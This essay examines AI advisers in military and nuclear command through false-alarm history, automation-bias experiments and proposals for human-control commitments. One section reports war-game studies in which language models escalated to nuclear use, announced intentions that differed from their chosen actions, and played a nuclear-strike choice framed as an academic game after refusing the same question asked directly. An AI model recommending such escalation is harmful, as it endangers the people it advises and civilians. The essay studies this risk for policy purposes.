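The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree about how often the last check fails. The earlier model has no term for people whom AI misleads, but one can be added. Suppose F false findings reach people who can order an attack, and each has a chance m of getting past everyone who might catch it. The expected number of false findings that people act on is then F · m. Keeping AI in an advisory role doesn't reduce F, and helps only because a person might catch the error, which makes m less than 1. With 20 false findings in a decade, people would act on one every fifty years if m were 1%, and on one a year if m were 50%.

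### From sensor to order

A mistake of this kind would matter most in nuclear command. US satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals mean an attack. Military advisers brief the president and set out the options. If the president orders a launch, officers confirm that the order is genuine and crews carry it out. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Warning and briefing take up part of that time, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

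AI could be used at every step. It could sort the sensor signals, estimate the probability that an attack is under way, draft and rank the president's options, or pass on the order. It would need executive authority only for the last step. An AI that gave a false warning or left out the most cautious option would be an adviser in Thierry's sense, like the chatbot in the ship case.

Governments have obvious reasons to keep AI out of the final decision, but automating it could make their threats more effective. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. A government that wants to frighten an enemy could therefore benefit from giving up the ability to change its mind.

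### False alarms that people caught, and aircraft they shot down

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. The false warning came from training exercise data that had got into the live system.

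On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the warning. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

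On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile heading for the battery, and its operators accepted this. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the plane if they had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing.

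On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that this battery was in a mode that fired automatically once its launchers were ready. The decision to fire on the F/A-18 was therefore delegated to a machine, much as it was with the Boeing software that kept pushing the nose down, whereas people made the final decision to fire on the Tornado and got it wrong.

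Petrov and the officers in Colorado didn't have much time either, but they had evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. The radar sites in 1979 would have detected real missiles no matter what the screens showed. The Patriot crew had to rely mostly on the Patriot system itself. The plane didn't answer the system's electronic request for identification, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

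Petrov also had a sense of how unlikely an attack was, and a calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in 100,000, then the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

Someone who believed the alarm because the system is "99% accurate" would be wrong 99 times in 100. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The numbers are invented, but a sensible officer has much less reason to dismiss an alarm in a crisis, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

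The errors caught in 1979 and 1983 don't prove that people usually catch them, because if somebody had missed one, there might be nobody left to make the comparison. The shootings of friendly aircraft in Iraq don't measure the failure rate either, since Patriot crews left a very large number of other friendly aircraft alone.

### How often people overrule a wrong machine

Experiments on automation bias can measure the failure rate directly, because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports one of the best known, in which students carried out a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always right.

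When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it gave an instruction that instruments on the same screen contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, so m was about 0.65 in that setting. The researchers later tested crews of two and found that a second person did little to help, which is worrying for any safeguard that relies on two people looking at the same display.

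Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
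|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the scans when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If the AI misgraded one scan in 100, their review would reduce the error rate to about one in 180. That reduction is useful, but few people would call it human control. Some of the radiologists' errors might have happened without the AI, since they also misgrade scans on their own.

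In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to war, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. Armed forces that are just starting to use chatbots may have a lot of staff who know only a little about AI.

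None of these people was a nuclear warning officer. Those officers train for years and have heard about Petrov, which is a good reason to expect a lower m in nuclear command. However, the machines in these experiments were wrong often enough for an attentive person to become suspicious. Operators of a warning system that makes one serious mistake in ten years get almost no practice at overruling it, and they would get even less with an AI that made fewer mistakes.

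### What gives people time to check

A cargo ship moves slowly, so officials could still recheck the intelligence after the aircraft had taken off. The more AI speeds up an operation, the less often this will be possible. Military Times reports that software generated hundreds of target coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, when the US hit more than 1,000 targets. One officer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. Fifty officers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, which might be enough to find a recent photograph.

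US forces hit a school in Minab during the campaign. CNN reported early findings that they had taken its coordinates from old intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target and, according to Military Times, were still waiting for an official explanation. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to the error, since a person with a paper list could also have used old data.

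The number of trained people also affects how much time there is. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI. He thinks there is no excuse for a command that doesn't verify its intelligence, but says targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the job. Such a shortage makes AI attractive to a military service, but also makes it dangerous because few people are available to check its output.

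The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and people to use appropriate judgment. But different parts of the military follow different procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output, according to Schuler's account of CNN's reporting. A source in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* complains that there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop is meant to prevent civilian deaths, and another says that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

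One simple remedy is to require reports to show which sentences came from AI and link to the original intelligence, so that a commander can check them without first becoming suspicious. In nuclear command, the time a leader has to decide depends largely on weapons and policy. Missiles based close to their targets shorten it, and so does a policy of launching before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate lengthen it, because a leader who trusts them can wait to see whether a warning is real.

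### War games played by language models

An AI adviser could also give dangerous advice based on accurate information. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In an early study, *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had the same model play eight invented nations interacting over 14 simulated days. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

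In a more recent and more elaborate study by Payne at King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

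Press accounts have often quoted a 95% figure from this study, which Payne gives for two different things. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95%. In 76% of the games, a model threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaces a choice with a more extreme one, turned it into all-out war.

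No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved a concession. When one side took nuclear action, its opponent reduced its own violence only 25% of the time.

For a human decision-maker, the most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne can't completely separate the deadline's effect from that of other differences between the scenarios, but if the effect is real, an AI adviser may be most aggressive when the human has the least time to question it.

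The game's rules gave the models a reason to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a big enough lead won the game. Winning never depended on how many people survived. A human player who cared only about winning might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne didn't run the game with human players for comparison. He did cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with human experts. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, although that game had no nuclear options.

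Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Two experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models chose among five responses, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers.

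That figure isn't directly comparable with Payne's 95%, because it counts individual answers and Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear threat or nuclear use, about 96% of games would include at least one. The number of decisions per game can therefore explain the threats, but it explains the use of nuclear weapons less well. The model most willing to use them in the multiple-choice test did so in 1.9% of its answers, and at that rate only about 45% of games would include nuclear use. Something else about Payne's game, possibly the reward for escalating, seems to have made the models more willing to use them.

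Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A commander who asks once wouldn't know that the model might answer differently if asked again. Asking several times is an easy way to find out, though it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate.

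The way researchers set up these tests can change what they find. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models had to make the last move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy couldn't retaliate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same choice was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

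Simulated choices can't show what a government would do with such advice. The games included nobody who could reject a recommendation, call the other side or ask for a better option. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how often an AI recommends a disastrous action in a real crisis and how often the people it advises would go along with it. The war games are weak evidence about the first number, as are the automation bias experiments about the second. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. His results are still a good reason to test, with and without a deadline, any model that a defence ministry wants to use.

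### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of such decisions.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. But Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's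 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The governments that promise human control of the decision to launch missiles did not vote for human control of the systems that lead up to it, where an AI adviser would work. A vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The US delegation objected to a related resolution on military AI because it feared centralised global control over the technology.

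American policy contains the same gap. The table compares four commitments by what they require people to control.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision |
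| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems |

The 2022 review is the broadest American commitment because it covers the information that reaches the president, but it was Biden administration policy, which a later government can replace. A framework accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 had similar wording, but Gulf News reports that the senators criticised the current administration for revoking the memorandum. The 2025 act is harder to undo because Congress passed it, but it says only that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision.

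Suppose an AI produces a map of incoming missiles, an estimate that the attack is 95% likely to be real, and a list of three options with a recommended one at the top. A president reads this for four minutes and chooses the recommended option. This would satisfy the US–China statement and the 2025 act, since a person made the decision and people carried it out. But if the map was wrong, the president had no more chance to notice than the Patriot crew did. Thierry's faked attack would also work here without anyone breaking a promise.

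A stronger promise would cover the evidence behind an order as well as the order itself. For example, governments could agree that people must confirm any warning of attack before it reaches a leader, using at least two kinds of sensor whose data did not pass through the same AI. They could also require that a person prepare at least one of the leader's options without using the AI's ranking. Other countries would find it hard to verify either rule, but a government has good reasons to follow both even if its rivals don't, because a false alarm endangers the country that believes it. China hosts the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two governments could use the talks around it to extend the Lima statement to cover evidence.

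### How AI could help the person who decides

Rules like these would still allow some AI in nuclear command, and some experts think excluding it altogether would be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, argues that using AI there has both benefits and risks. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and a machine can be more reliable than a tired person at routine work. If AI processed sensor data faster and more accurately, leaders would have better information and more time to think about it. In the terms used above, this would reduce F, the number of false findings, and might also reduce m.

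A human making the final decision might not prevent disaster, because the AI system advising them could be wrong and automation bias could lead them to trust it anyway. AI systems tend to fail in situations that differ from their training data, and there is no data from a real nuclear war, so developers would have to rely on simulations. A system that performs perfectly in simulations could still fail when it encounters something nobody thought to simulate, such as an unusual reflection of sunlight off clouds. Its good record until then would make people more inclined to believe it.

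Letting AI cast doubt on a warning but never confirm one would keep some of the benefit with less of the risk. The system could compare an alarm with past false alarms, look for signs of a faulty sensor, and list reasons an officer might want to wait. Its mistakes could delay the response to a real attack, which would be serious but bearable for a country whose submarines can still retaliate. A system that confirms alarms could help start a nuclear war by mistake.

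An AI meant to question warnings would also need its own evidence. In 1979, an AI that read only the data on the warning centre's screens would have seen very convincing signs of a Soviet attack. To catch the error, it would have needed a separate connection to the satellites and radars, like the one the officers used.
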